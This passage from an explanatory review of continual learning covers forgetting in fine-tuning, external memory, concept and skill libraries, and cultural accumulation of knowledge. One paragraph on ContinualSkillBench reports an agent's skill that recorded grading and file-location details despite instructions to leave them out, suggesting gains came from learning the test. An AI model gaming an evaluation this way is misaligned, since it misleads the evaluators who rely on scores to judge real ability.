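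The varied examples mostly protected the facts that the model already knew. In another experiment, the team trained the model on one fact and then on ten more. The model could still answer 44 to 48% of questions about the first fact when the later ten came with varied examples, but only 8 to 9% when they came as repeated sentences. How the team had trained the first fact made no clear difference. Repetition may have caused more forgetting because it moves the weights further, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for the size of the updates.

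In 54 cases from the repeated-sentence training, the model later failed every question about a fact it had learned but still gave the original sentence a higher probability than before learning it. Typically, 69% of the increase from learning remained. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. The model may have kept part of the old knowledge but lost the ability to retrieve it, although the experiment did not show that the lost answers could be recovered.

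Even with varied examples, the twenty updates damaged unrelated abilities. The model's score on 100 questions testing mathematics, general knowledge and following a format fell from 81% to 62%. The team also tried forcing each update to change the weights in different directions, so that the updates would interfere less with each other. This raised the final score on applying and combining earlier facts from 44.4% to only 46.7%.

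More targeted protection may work better when the new training text differs greatly from the old. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of the forgetting to output embeddings, the numbers a model uses to calculate each token's probability. The damage was concentrated in tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. A one-line change to the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, removed 39 to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings where training was stable. Combined with replay, it removed 80% in a test with a Qwen model and Korean text. Repairing the damaged embeddings after training recovered less than 5%, so the embeddings have to be protected during training.

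### Letting the model write its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) presents SEAL, a method in which the model writes the varied examples itself. Given a passage, the model generates a "self-edit", usually a list of the passage's implications. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights. The copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards self-edits that lead to better answers, so the model gradually gets better at writing its own training material.

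Without any training on the passages, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the raw passage raised this to only 33.5%. Training on the model's self-edits raised it to 39.7% before reinforcement learning and 47.0% after, slightly above the 46.3% from text written by the much larger GPT-4.1. When the model learned 200 passages in one training run, it scored 43.8% with self-edits and 39.4% with GPT-4.1's text.

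SEAL also learned to choose how to train on visual puzzles, such as whether to add rotated copies of the examples and how many times to go through them. Its choices led to correct answers 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the team chose because a model of this size could solve them with the right training settings.

SEAL teaches a model to learn from a passage but not to retain what it learned from earlier ones. When Zweiger and colleagues had a model learn passages one at a time, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell. *STABLE* (2025) therefore adds a gate that checks each self-edit for signs of forgetting and, if it finds them, rejects the edit or reduces its effect. SEAL also takes 30 to 45 seconds to test each self-edit and needs a set of questions for every passage. A company could write such questions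 for Monday's discovery about yen, but writing them for everything an agent comes across would require much of the human work that SEAL is meant to avoid.

### Changing fewer weights

Lin and colleagues instead limit which weights can change. Their model contains a memory layer, a table with a million slots of trainable numbers. The model looks up only 32 slots per token in each of four parallel searches, so any piece of text uses a tiny part of the table. Training every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of those slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Sparse memory fine-tuning therefore gives each slot $i$ the score

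$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{n_i + 1}$$

where $c(i)$ is how often the new text uses the slot, $B$ is a sample of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that use it. A high score means that the slot is busy with the new text but rarely used otherwise. In the main test on single facts, training changed the 500 highest-scoring slots and froze everything else.

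The team taught a 1.3-billion-weight model a thousand trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions. The model's score fell by 89% when they trained all its weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by only 11% with sparse memory. With sparse memory, the model learned the new facts at least as well as it did with the other two methods.

This model had its memory layer from the beginning of pretraining, but most existing models have none. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) therefore added memory layers to an already pretrained model with half a billion weights and trained it on medical exam questions.

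| | Medical exam accuracy | General trivia accuracy | Error in predicting ordinary text (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| All weights | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The model with sparse memory forgot almost nothing, but it also learned only about half as much medicine. The experiment doesn't rule out that LoRA would also have forgotten less if its training had stopped earlier. But Lin and colleagues tried a range of settings for each method and found a better balance between learning and forgetting with sparse memory. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also reports little forgetting when adding memory to pretrained models. The evidence is good for learning facts in small models, but there is much less evidence for learning skills.

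Hope, the architecture Google built to demonstrate Nested Learning, puts its fast and slow weights in a series of blocks that update on different schedules. Google's first results covered language modelling, common-sense reasoning and finding facts in long texts, so they can't be compared directly with the results for sparse memory.

### Staying close to what the model already does

Some training methods cause less forgetting than others, even when every weight can change. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers supplied by someone else. The two methods did about equally well on new tasks, but reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better.

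They explained this by how much training had changed the model's answers. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the probabilities that two versions of a model give to an answer $y$. The divergence is zero if the versions agree completely, and grows as they come apart. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports an $R^2$ of 0.96 between this measure and forgetting in the experiments, which is extremely close for such different training runs. The team measured the divergence only on questions from the new task, so developers could use it as a warning even without the old training data.

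In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has just produced. The reward makes some of those answers more likely, which keeps the model near its starting point. Learning to copy a supplied answer can change the model's behaviour much more, because that answer may be one the model would almost never have given.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, though, and many tasks don't have one. Self-distillation replaces the reward with a demonstration (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, 2026). The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and a worked example, while the student sees only the question and writes an answer. At each token of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student learns to answer without the example, which in effect moves knowledge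 from the context window into the weights. The team reports that models learned better and forgot much less than with supervised fine-tuning, and that a single model learned several skills in sequence without losing any.

But self-distillation does not limit how far the student moves towards the teacher. *iSDFT* (2026) observes that self-distillation treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete solution at every token, and describes this as a choice for maximum plasticity. The method also works only if the model can use the demonstration in context, because otherwise the student has little to learn from the teacher.

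O'Neill and colleagues tested related methods on their invented facts. After learning twenty facts, the model correctly answered 13% of questions about the earlier ones when it had learned from answers written by the teacher, and 27% or 31% when it had learned from its own. Practising on its own answers helped the model remember, as *RL's Razor* suggests, but supervised training on varied examples helped more, with a score of 46%.

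### What context and external memory can hold

The context window is usually the best place for a single fact. When O'Neill and colleagues put invented facts in the original Qwen3-4B's prompt, it correctly answered 83% of questions that required applying them or combining them with other knowledge. When they instead trained facts into the model's weights with varied examples, it correctly answered about 46% of such questions after all twenty updates. The gap is large, though the two tests used different facts.

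The experiment also showed that changing the weights can damage learning in context. After the twenty updates, the model's score with new facts in its prompt fell from 83% to 74%. A company that trained its billing agent on each week's work could therefore make the agent worse at using its notes.

External memory suits exact information that changes. If the company changes how it rounds dinars, a programmer can correct one line in a note and check that the old rule is gone, which is hard to do with a model's weights. Notes work less well for skills that take many examples to learn or that nobody can put into words.

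Two other methods fall between context and weights. In test-time training, the model updates some of its weights while it reads the current input. One version, In-place TTT, discards these changes before the next input, so they act more like working memory than lasting knowledge. Cartridges leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a compact substitute for a long document. The substitute consists of the internal numbers that the model would normally compute from text in its context window. It takes up as much space as about 2,000 tokens, however long the document is, but it must be retrained when the document changes.

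Even if updates caused no forgetting, companies would have another reason to leave a model's weights alone. Yejin Choi's warning about safety tests also applies to benchmark reports and integration tests, which cover only the specific weights that were tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing this certification is the main drawback of updating a released model. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing its released file, but one of the eight steps in its argument is unresolved, and the method is research, not yet evidence of a working product. Notes only partly avoid the problem, because they can also change what a system does.

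### Different changes call for different methods

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) runs the same tests on context, compressed memory and weights. It compares eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. Two of the methods don't change the weights. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE builds up a file of advice. Four others train the weights. These are supervised fine-tuning, self-distillation, GRPO, which compares the rewards of several answers to the same question, and SDPO, which learns from pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. The remaining two methods are Cartridges and In-place TTT.

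To test learning in new fields, the team taught the model tool use, then finance, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. Only self-distillation left all three final scores at or above their starting values. Cartridges and In-place TTT forgot less than the prompt methods but did not steadily improve. The scoring may exaggerate how much knowledge was lost, because each field required its own answer format and a right answer in the wrong format scored zero.

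Facts that change seemed to call for a different method. The team collected facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and others that had not. GEPA did best on the changed facts because it could write them into the prompt, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. With self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved on the changed facts without a comparable loss on the unchanged ones. The researchers concluded that a method good at preserving old knowledge may fail when some of that knowledge needs replacing, a failure they call "catastrophic memorizing".

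Their own follow-up still supports the finding that self-distillation is slow to update facts, but it weakens the evidence that other facts are corrupted in the process. Many of the original Wikipedia changes had only been changes of format or wording, and the scoring gave no credit for answers that were nearly right. The team removed the doubtful changes, rewrote the questions and allowed partial credit. Self-distillation then did no harm to unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. Even the best methods, GRPO and SDPO, learned very little, each scoring about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

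The ranking changed again when useful information was scarce. The model read companies' annual reports, one year at a time from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO became less accurate on both past and future years, probably because the outcome it learned from was mostly noise. The two prompt methods also did badly on future years. Cartridges stayed between 55 and 58% accuracy, while self-distillation rose to about 62% on future years. The 62% figure needs caution because the test used 50 reports per year and, by the end, 2020 was the only future year left. It appears to mean 31 correct answers, where guessing would give 25.

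These tests support the paper's claim that no method was best for every kind of change. They used one small model with its reasoning mode switched off and left out replay and sparse memory, so they do not establish a firm ranking of methods. In the billing example, the results suggest that the company should not expect one method to teach an agent both a new programming language and last week's change to a refund rule.

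The final experiment was closer to an agent's ordinary work. Each task was a chain of steps in an app, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a message. ACE's file of advice raised the success of a 32-billion-weight model on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The researchers did not test the advice on separate chains, so some of this gain may have come from practising on the same ones. Training the eight-billion-weight model on successful runs by larger models raised its success from zero to 40%. On ten-step chains, it succeeded only 6.7% of the time even after training.

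The agent had a record of its earlier steps in the same conversation throughout each chain. A larger context window did not solve the problem. On three-step email chains, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 7% of the time with a window of a million tokens, while DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 30% of the time with a window of 128,000. According to the paper, this suggests that the difficulty lies in using a long record, not in storing it. Gemini was also weaker on single-step tasks, where it succeeded 47% of the time to DeepSeek's 70%, but its success rate fell by a larger proportion as the chains grew longer.

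## Forming concepts and skills that later learning can use

An agent could remember everything it learned and still learn slowly, because what it can learn next depends on the terms it has for describing the world. Russell compares copper with "arglebarglium", his name for an equally large collection of atoms picked at random from the universe. Copper has a density, a melting point and a range of uses, and an agent that learns these from one piece can apply them to others. Hardly any generalisations hold for arglebarglium, so an agent whose vocabulary consisted of such words could memorise observations all its life without finding a regularity.

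A learner also needs some idea of which information is relevant to a question. Every invoice in the billing software has a customer, a date, a total and a currency. An agent that treated all four as equally likely causes of the error would need many more examples than one that gave the currency more weight from the start.

### Knowing which details matter

The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the word "overhypothesis" for knowledge that determines which hypotheses are worth considering. In Russell's traffic example, a sensible person assumes before looking at any data that the day of the week, the weather and recent accidents could matter, and that the masses of black holes could not. She can't predict Friday's traffic from these assumptions alone, but they leave her with far less to examine. Making them takes only ordinary knowledge of the world, not expertise in traffic.

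Some overhypotheses come from experience. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how this could work, starting from an example of Goodman's. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each contains either only black marbles or only white ones. She then draws one black marble from a new bag and concludes that the rest are black too. She can conclude this from a single marble because she has learned an overhypothesis from the earlier bags, that all the marbles in a bag are the same colour.

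Their model learns about individual bags and about bags in general at the same time. For bags in general it estimates two numbers, $\beta$, the average share of black marbles, and $\alpha$, which is small if each bag tends to have a single colour and large if the bags are all similar mixtures. For given values of these numbers, after one black marble from a new bag, the expected share of black marbles in that bag is

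$$\frac{1 + \alpha\beta}{1 + \alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the model's expected values before any data, the share is 75%. After ten all-white and ten all-black bags, the model predicted 99%, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.02. If the earlier bags had all been mixtures, with $\alpha = 10$ and a quarter of the marbles black, the predicted share after the same single marble would be only 32%. A version of the model that couldn't learn $\alpha$ and $\beta$ predicted 75% regardless of the other bags.

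Children seem to learn something similar about shape. Linda Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds made-up names for four kinds of object, in an experiment that Kemp and colleagues used to test their model. The two examples of each kind had the same shape but different colours and textures. Eight weeks later, the experimenters showed the children an object of an unfamiliar kind and asked for another one like it. The children chose the object with the matching shape 70% of the time, or 65% when the team repeated the experiment. Children don't normally show this preference at that age. They had also begun to use more names for objects outside the laboratory, so what they had learned about names in general apparently helped them learn particular ones.

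Variety seems to matter more than repetition for this kind of learning. Given 64 marbles in total, the model learned most about bags in general from two marbles in each of 32 bags. With one marble per bag, it learned nothing about whether bags are uniform. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, it learned a lot about those two bags but little about a new bag. By the same reasoning, the billing agent would learn more about currencies in general from two invoices in each of many currencies than from a thousand invoices in yen.

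Kemp and colleagues specified in advance that objects in their model have a shape, a colour and a texture. The model could handle new colours and learn that shape matters more than colour, but it couldn't add a new property to these three.

### When a new concept pays for itself

Russell describes a robot that learns backgammon by watching people play. It notices that players usually move one or two pieces, but that they can move three or four after any of six particular rolls, from a pair of ones up to a pair of sixes. The robot could state this rule by listing all six rolls. If its learning program can add definitions to its vocabulary, it can define "doubles" as a roll in which the two dice are equal and state the rule more briefly. Philosophers of science once attributed such discoveries to intuition, insight or inspiration. Herbert Simon and other AI researchers objected that an algorithm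 can discover new concepts if the hypotheses it searches include definitions of new terms.

The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose that listing one roll costs one unit, so a rule that lists all six costs 6, and five such rules cost 30. If defining "doubles" costs 3 units and each use of the word costs 1, the five rules cost $3 + 5 = 8$. In general, a concept that costs $d$ to define and $u$ to use, and replaces a description of cost $c$, pays for itself after $n$ uses if

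$$n(c - u) > d.$$

The definition of "doubles" is so short that the concept saves space even with one rule, which takes 4 units instead of 6. If the definition took 12 units, the concept would save space only when at least three rules used it. Two rules would take 14 units instead of 12, and three would take 15 instead of 18.

A shorter theory can also make better predictions. If a robot had seen only four of the six doubles, its list would omit the other two, but the rule that the dice are equal would cover all six.

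Finding the right definition is much harder than checking whether it is useful. Two dice can land in 36 ways, so there are $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, sets of rolls that a concept could cover. The robot can easily find "doubles" among them only because it already has the concept of equality. If it builds definitions from ten basic terms, there are a thousand possible strings of three terms and ten billion strings of ten. This growth is why the methods that Russell knew of in 2019 worked only in fairly simple cases.

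### DreamCoder's growing library

One way to reduce the search is to find simple concepts first and build harder ones from them. The *DreamCoder* system (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) does this for computer programs. It takes a set of tasks, such as turning one list of numbers into another, with a few examples of each, and repeats a cycle of three phases.

In the first phase, the system searches for a short program that solves each task. In the second, it looks for parts that its solutions have in common and adds the most useful ones to a library $L$. The aim is to minimise

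$$-\log P[L] + \sum_x \min_{\rho} \left( -\log P[x \mid \rho]\, P[\rho \mid L] \right)$$

where $x$ is a task and $\rho$ is any rewritten version of the program that solved it. The first term is the length of the library. The sum is the length of all the solutions when the library supplies their vocabulary, plus a penalty for any that fit their task poorly. This is the same trade-off as in the backgammon example.

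The rewriting matters because two programs can share an idea without sharing any text. One of the system's first solutions doubled every number in a list, and another subtracted one from every number. After rewriting, both contained "map", a function that applies an operation to each item in a list. There were about $10^{14}$ ways to rewrite the programs, and checking them one by one would have taken centuries. The team found a compact way to represent them all that took minutes to compute.

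In the third phase, the system trains a neural network to predict which library functions a new task will need. A set of 100 to 200 tasks is too small to train such a network, so half of the training data comes from "dreams", problems that the system makes up by combining library functions at random. The other half comes from tasks the system has solved, partly so that the network doesn't forget them.

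The difficulty of the search grows roughly as $b^{k}$, where $k$ is the length of the program and $b$ is the number of plausible functions at each step. The last two phases reduce $k$ and $b$. A larger library makes programs shorter but gives the system more functions to choose from, and the network offsets this by ruling out most of them.

The library made it much easier for DreamCoder to learn to sort a list. DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest number, and then used that to find the $n$th largest. With this last function, it could sort a list in five function calls, and it found the program in less than ten minutes. Written in the original vocabulary, the same program needs 32 calls, and a brute-force search would take more than $10^{72}$ years to find it. DreamCoder also improved from solving 3.7% of a set of text-editing problems to solving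 79.6%. When Ellis and colleagues gave it data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, it worked out the basics of vector algebra and then learned 93% of the laws and identities. It also learned a general inverse-square law, which it then used for both gravity and electric force.

Compression accounted for part of the success. Versions that stored whole solutions in the library, without breaking them into reusable parts, solved fewer new tasks. Having more layers of concepts in the library also correlated with solving more tasks, but that alone doesn't show that the extra layers were the cause.

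DreamCoder clearly meets this field's definition of cumulative learning, because the concepts it learned earlier made it possible to learn later ones. But it learned in small domains that people had prepared. They chose tasks with a lot in common, and for each physical law they supplied numbers that satisfied the equation, so the system never had to decide what to measure.

### Skills that language models write for themselves

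Skills play the same role in action that concepts play in description. Russell points out that buying a plane ticket involves millions of small movements, yet people can treat it as a single step when planning because it is already in their culture's library of actions. In 1910, getting a seat on a plane would have taken research, letters and negotiations with aviation pioneers.

Voyager, a 2023 agent that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, was an early attempt to give a language model such a library. GPT-4 wrote a short program for each task, and the harness stored the programs that worked, along with descriptions of what they did. When a later task matched a description, the harness retrieved the program, and GPT-4 could use it in a new one. Searching for programs was much easier than in DreamCoder because GPT-4 could already program.

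By 2026, a skill was more often a document with instructions and sometimes code. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) reports that major agent platforms, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, had adopted such skills as an open standard. People write many of these skills, but an agent can also write its own after finishing a task.

Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues at Meta applied the idea to reasoning in *Metacognitive Reuse* (2025). Models that solve mathematics problems in long chains of thought often work out the same formula repeatedly. The researchers had a model solve a problem, criticise its own solution, and then write short instructions, called "behaviors", that might help with similar problems. One, named "systematic counting", is to consider what each digit contributes without overlap, which prevents missed cases and double counting. The team collected these instructions in a handbook and put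 relevant ones in the prompt for each new problem. Models then used up to 46% fewer tokens in their reasoning, and their accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

The saving is real, but the method has no equivalent of DreamCoder's test for whether a concept is worth keeping. From 60 competition problems, each attempted 16 times, the model wrote 1,457 behaviours, and the system added 40 of them to the prompt for each new problem. Didolkar and colleagues argue that this adds little time or expense, since a model processes prompt text faster than it writes new text, and companies often charge less for prompt text. Many of the behaviours describe textbook material, such as the formula for combining overlapping probabilities. The handbook saved the model from deriving this material again, but the material wasn't a new discovery.

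In another experiment, behaviours raised accuracy by up to 10% compared with simply asking the model to revise its work. But the behaviours came from earlier attempts at the same problem, so the experiment did not test whether they transfer to new problems.

### Libraries that nobody borrowed from

A higher score does not show that a system is using its library. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems for mathematics whose developers had reported better results from learning reusable tools. One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes formal proofs and had collected over 20,000 lemmas, small proven results that a later proof can cite. Only 1,233 of these lemmas appeared in the prompts for its final, successful attempts. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. When lemmas that shared only a name were also counted as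 reused, the total rose to six.

The other system, TroVE, writes Python functions to solve word problems. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran it on 3,201 questions, it ended up with 15 functions. It reused two of them, a test for perfect squares and a test for primes, in correct answers to a total of three questions.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then removed the opportunity for reuse. With a separate library for each problem, LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer problem in a test of 12. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four subjects tested. Its accuracy in number theory rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. The researchers think both systems had improved for other reasons. LEGO-Prover got to retry failed steps after feedback from a proof checker, and TroVE generated 15 answers to each question and chose the most common one.

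This is strong evidence against the original explanation for these two systems, but weaker evidence that language models can't build useful libraries. TroVE used a model with only seven billion weights. The questions may also have had too little in common, and standard Python libraries already contained much of what the questions did share. In terms of the formula for "doubles", both the number of uses and the saving per use were small, so even a good learner might have kept hardly anything.

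### ContinualSkillBench

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) gave agents more opportunity to reuse skills. It has 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. The tasks become harder as the agent progresses. In finance, the agent first finds a company's cash holdings in a table, later calculates growth rates and liquidity ratios, and eventually writes a program to work out a company's cost of capital. About 70% of the tasks after the first require at least one main skill from an earlier task, according to an automatic comparison of the skills each task needs.

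For each task, the agent receives the instructions and its current skills, does the work, and gets a score with feedback. It can then write a new skill or revise an old one. The researchers tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and two much newer models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. They compared agents that did the tasks in sequence with agents that started each task afresh.

Working in sequence helped in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, counting only tasks for which both agents produced a valid answer. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.078, or about 17%. But agents that work in sequence also keep the record and feedback from earlier tasks, which might help even if they never write a skill. Guan and colleagues therefore also tested agents that kept the record but could not write or change skills, using the two newer models in law, finance and healthcare.

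| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Each task afresh | 0.469 |
| Record and feedback, no skill writing | 0.585 |
| Record, feedback and skill writing | 0.582 |

On average, agents with written skills did no better than agents without them. On questions with one exact answer, agents with skills did better in five of six comparisons and equally well in the sixth, but on open-ended questions, agents without skills did better in five of six. *SkillLearnBench* likewise found that learned skills help most when a task has a clear workflow and can make performance worse when it doesn't. A fixed procedure is useful for extracting a figure from an annual report, but it may limit an answer to a patient's question.

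Some of the learning may have been about the test itself. GPT-5.3-Codex answered 32% of the exact-answer healthcare questions correctly when it started each one afresh, and 86% when it worked in sequence, with or without skills. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from better medical reasoning and how much from learning what form the answers should take. One of Claude Opus 4.7's skills, for medical advice, includes the location for saving the answer and a reminder that a language model may grade it against a list of criteria, although the instructions had told agents to avoid details like file locations. An agent can reuse these details on later test questions, but they wouldn't help a doctor.

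The weaker model, GPT-4o, wrote 384 skills across the five fields, while the stronger one, GPT-5.3-Codex, wrote 205 and used them more often. Another model graded the text of the skills, giving GPT-4o's an average of 5.68 and GPT-5.3-Codex's 7.94. Guan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o tended to save narrow, separate lessons, while GPT-5.3-Codex combined related ones. For example, one of GPT-4o's skills is a few lines of code that select trading data between two dates. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a procedure for checking that a figure from a financial table matches the question in its period, its units and what it includes.

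A better library did not reliably bring a larger benefit, though. The average gain from working in sequence was 0.077 for GPT-4o, 0.098 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.058 for Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison of libraries covers only two models, which differ in much more than their ability to generalise. Below a certain level of ability, an agent can't build a library at all. Guan and colleagues stopped a trial with the smaller Qwen3-32B after 32 tasks because more than half of its shell commands were failing.

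### Concepts inside a network's weights

Neural networks also form concepts, although not in a list that people can read. Russell was intrigued that image-recognition networks find features such as eyes, legs and stripes with very simple learning algorithms, despite the enormous number of possible concepts. He thought that understanding how they do this might help machines form concepts for science. Networks can learn overhypotheses too. Kemp and colleagues, whose own model learned to group solid objects by shape and substances by material, describe a network by Eliana Colunga and Linda Smith that learned to do much the same. Kemp's group mainly objected that it is hard to tell which overhypothesis such a network has learned. That makes the network less useful for explaining how children learn, but it can still use the overhypothesis.

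A written skill can also become part of the weights. Didolkar and colleagues trained smaller models on solutions that a larger model had written using behaviours from its handbook. The smaller models never saw the handbook, but they solved more competition problems than models trained on ordinary solutions. The two sets of training solutions were almost equally accurate (44.4% and 42.7% correct), so better answers probably don't explain the difference. Storing skills in the weights also avoids a weakness of the handbook, which the system can consult only at the start of a problem.

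A model's weights often already contain the concepts that people have written about. The billing agent's training data almost certainly included the idea of a currency's smallest unit, so the agent's note only has to connect that idea with the company's code. When a concept is one that nobody has used before, the agent has to define it in words it already knows and keep the definition in its notes, unless a developer retrains the model and risks making it forget earlier learning.

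A written definition may be enough for a model to use a new concept. O'Neill and colleagues found that a small model applied invented facts better when they were in its prompt than when it had learned them in its weights. Those were single facts, whereas DreamCoder's method for sorting a list depended on concepts built on one another four layers deep.

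## Passing knowledge between agents and generations

DreamCoder built its layers of concepts inside a single program, but people mostly build theirs over many lifetimes. The person who wrote the billing software did not also invent arithmetic, bookkeeping and programming languages. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared this accumulation to a ratchet, which turns in only one direction. Someone invents a primitive version of a tool, and others use it, perhaps unchanged for generations, until someone improves it. The group then keeps the improved version instead of returning to the old one.

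*What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) reduces the many definitions of this process to four core criteria: an individual or group changes its behaviour, usually by learning on its own; others learn the new behaviour from that individual or group; the behaviour improves performance; and the cycle repeats, so performance keeps improving. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but no meerkat has improved on the practice, so it fails the last criterion.

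Pigeons can meet all four. In an experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, one pigeon learned a route home and then flew it with an inexperienced partner. The experimenters repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one. After five generations, the routes were shorter than those of lone birds or fixed pairs that had flown the same number of times. Accumulation in this minimal sense therefore requires neither language nor insight. But the pigeons were improving a single behaviour with a fixed optimum. In human culture, later discoveries also depend on earlier ones, separate traditions combine, and inventions create new problems to solve, as cars did for tyre makers.

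### Paper planes and video games

Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, reproduced the ratchet effect in a laboratory with 100 people in ten chains of ten. A new person joined each chain every two and a half minutes, watched the others for five minutes, and then had five minutes to make a paper aeroplane. The experimenters kept every plane on display, labelled with the distance it flew. The first planes in the chains flew 2.3 metres on average, and the tenth flew 7.1 metres. Each person made only one plane, so individual practice can't explain the gain. In a second experiment, the average height of towers made from spaghetti and modelling clay rose from 34 cm to 53 cm.

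Designs from the same chain resembled one another more than designs from different chains did, which suggests that people were copying and adjusting what they saw. However, the experiment did not test whether one person making ten planes in a row would have done just as well.

*Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) compared chains of players with lone learners on video games. Eighty people formed ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple games with unexplained rules and had two lives per game. Afterwards, they wrote a message for the next player. The text box already contained the message they had received, which they could add to, edit or delete. Part of their pay depended on how well the next player did.

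The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average. A separate group played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average lone player, in roughly the same number of lives. The players in the chains seem to have lost very little by writing down what they had learned and handing it to a stranger.

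The messages grew from a median of two sentences to six. Over the generations, players added fewer basic facts about how the blocks behaved and somewhat more general strategies. Players who did well also changed the message more than those who did badly, which protected the chain from weak players. Sometimes a player failed the first level right after someone had won the whole game, and the next player, reading much the same message, also won. The prefilled text box probably helped, and Tessler and colleagues caution that players who started from a blank page might not have accumulated as much.

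### How much each generation keeps

A small calculation can illustrate why losses matter so much. Suppose each generation keeps a share $r$ of the knowledge $K$ it inherits and adds a fixed amount $g$ of its own:

$$K_{t+1} = rK_t + g.$$

If each generation adds an amount of knowledge $g$ and keeps a fraction $r$ of what it inherits, knowledge grows until each generation loses as much as it adds, at a level of $g/(1-r)$. With $g = 10$, that ceiling is 20 if each generation keeps half of what it inherits, and 200 if it keeps 95%. Doubling the rate of discovery would double either ceiling. At 95% retention, a group could also double the ceiling by cutting its losses from 5% to 2.5%.

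If old knowledge also helps with new discoveries, each generation adds a further $aK$. The ceiling becomes $g/(1-r-a)$, which is 500 for $r = 0.95$ and $a = 0.03$. At $r + a = 1$ there is no ceiling, and knowledge grows by 10 units per generation indefinitely. Above 1, growth accelerates. To reach $r + a = 1$, a group that forgets half of what it inherits would need each unit of knowledge to produce 0.5 units of new knowledge per generation, compared with 0.05 units for a group that forgets 5%. In reality, retention may fall as knowledge grows. Mesoudi and Thornton describe models in which accumulation slows because each new generation has more to learn, which could restore the ceiling.

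Retention also depends on how many people a learner can learn from. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled a population in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better through luck or experiment. The average skill changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where $\alpha$ is the typical loss in copying, $\beta$ measures how much the copies vary, and $N$ is the number of learners. More learners produce more lucky improvements for the next generation to copy. Variation helps for the same reason. If everyone makes the same mistake, nobody produces a better version.

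The skill improves only if the number of learners, $N$, is greater than $e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$. This threshold is about 620 people for a skill with $\alpha/\beta = 7$ and 1,670 for a harder one with $\alpha/\beta = 8$. If a population fell from 4,000 learners to 1,000, the easier skill would keep improving while the harder one declined.

Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians lost bone tools and probably warm clothing after rising seas cut them off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Some archaeologists dispute this explanation and argue that the Tasmanians gave up things they no longer needed. The model also assumes that everyone can tell who is most skilled. Better evidence supports the general point that learners benefit from a choice of teachers. The review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues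 in which people learned complex tasks such as tying knots. Chains of learners improved much more when newcomers could watch five predecessors rather than one.

A computer can copy a file or a set of weights without loss, which seems to give software an enormous advantage in passing on knowledge. But even a perfect copy of a note contains only what its writer put into it, and the reader still has to understand it.

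### Agents that watch their predecessors

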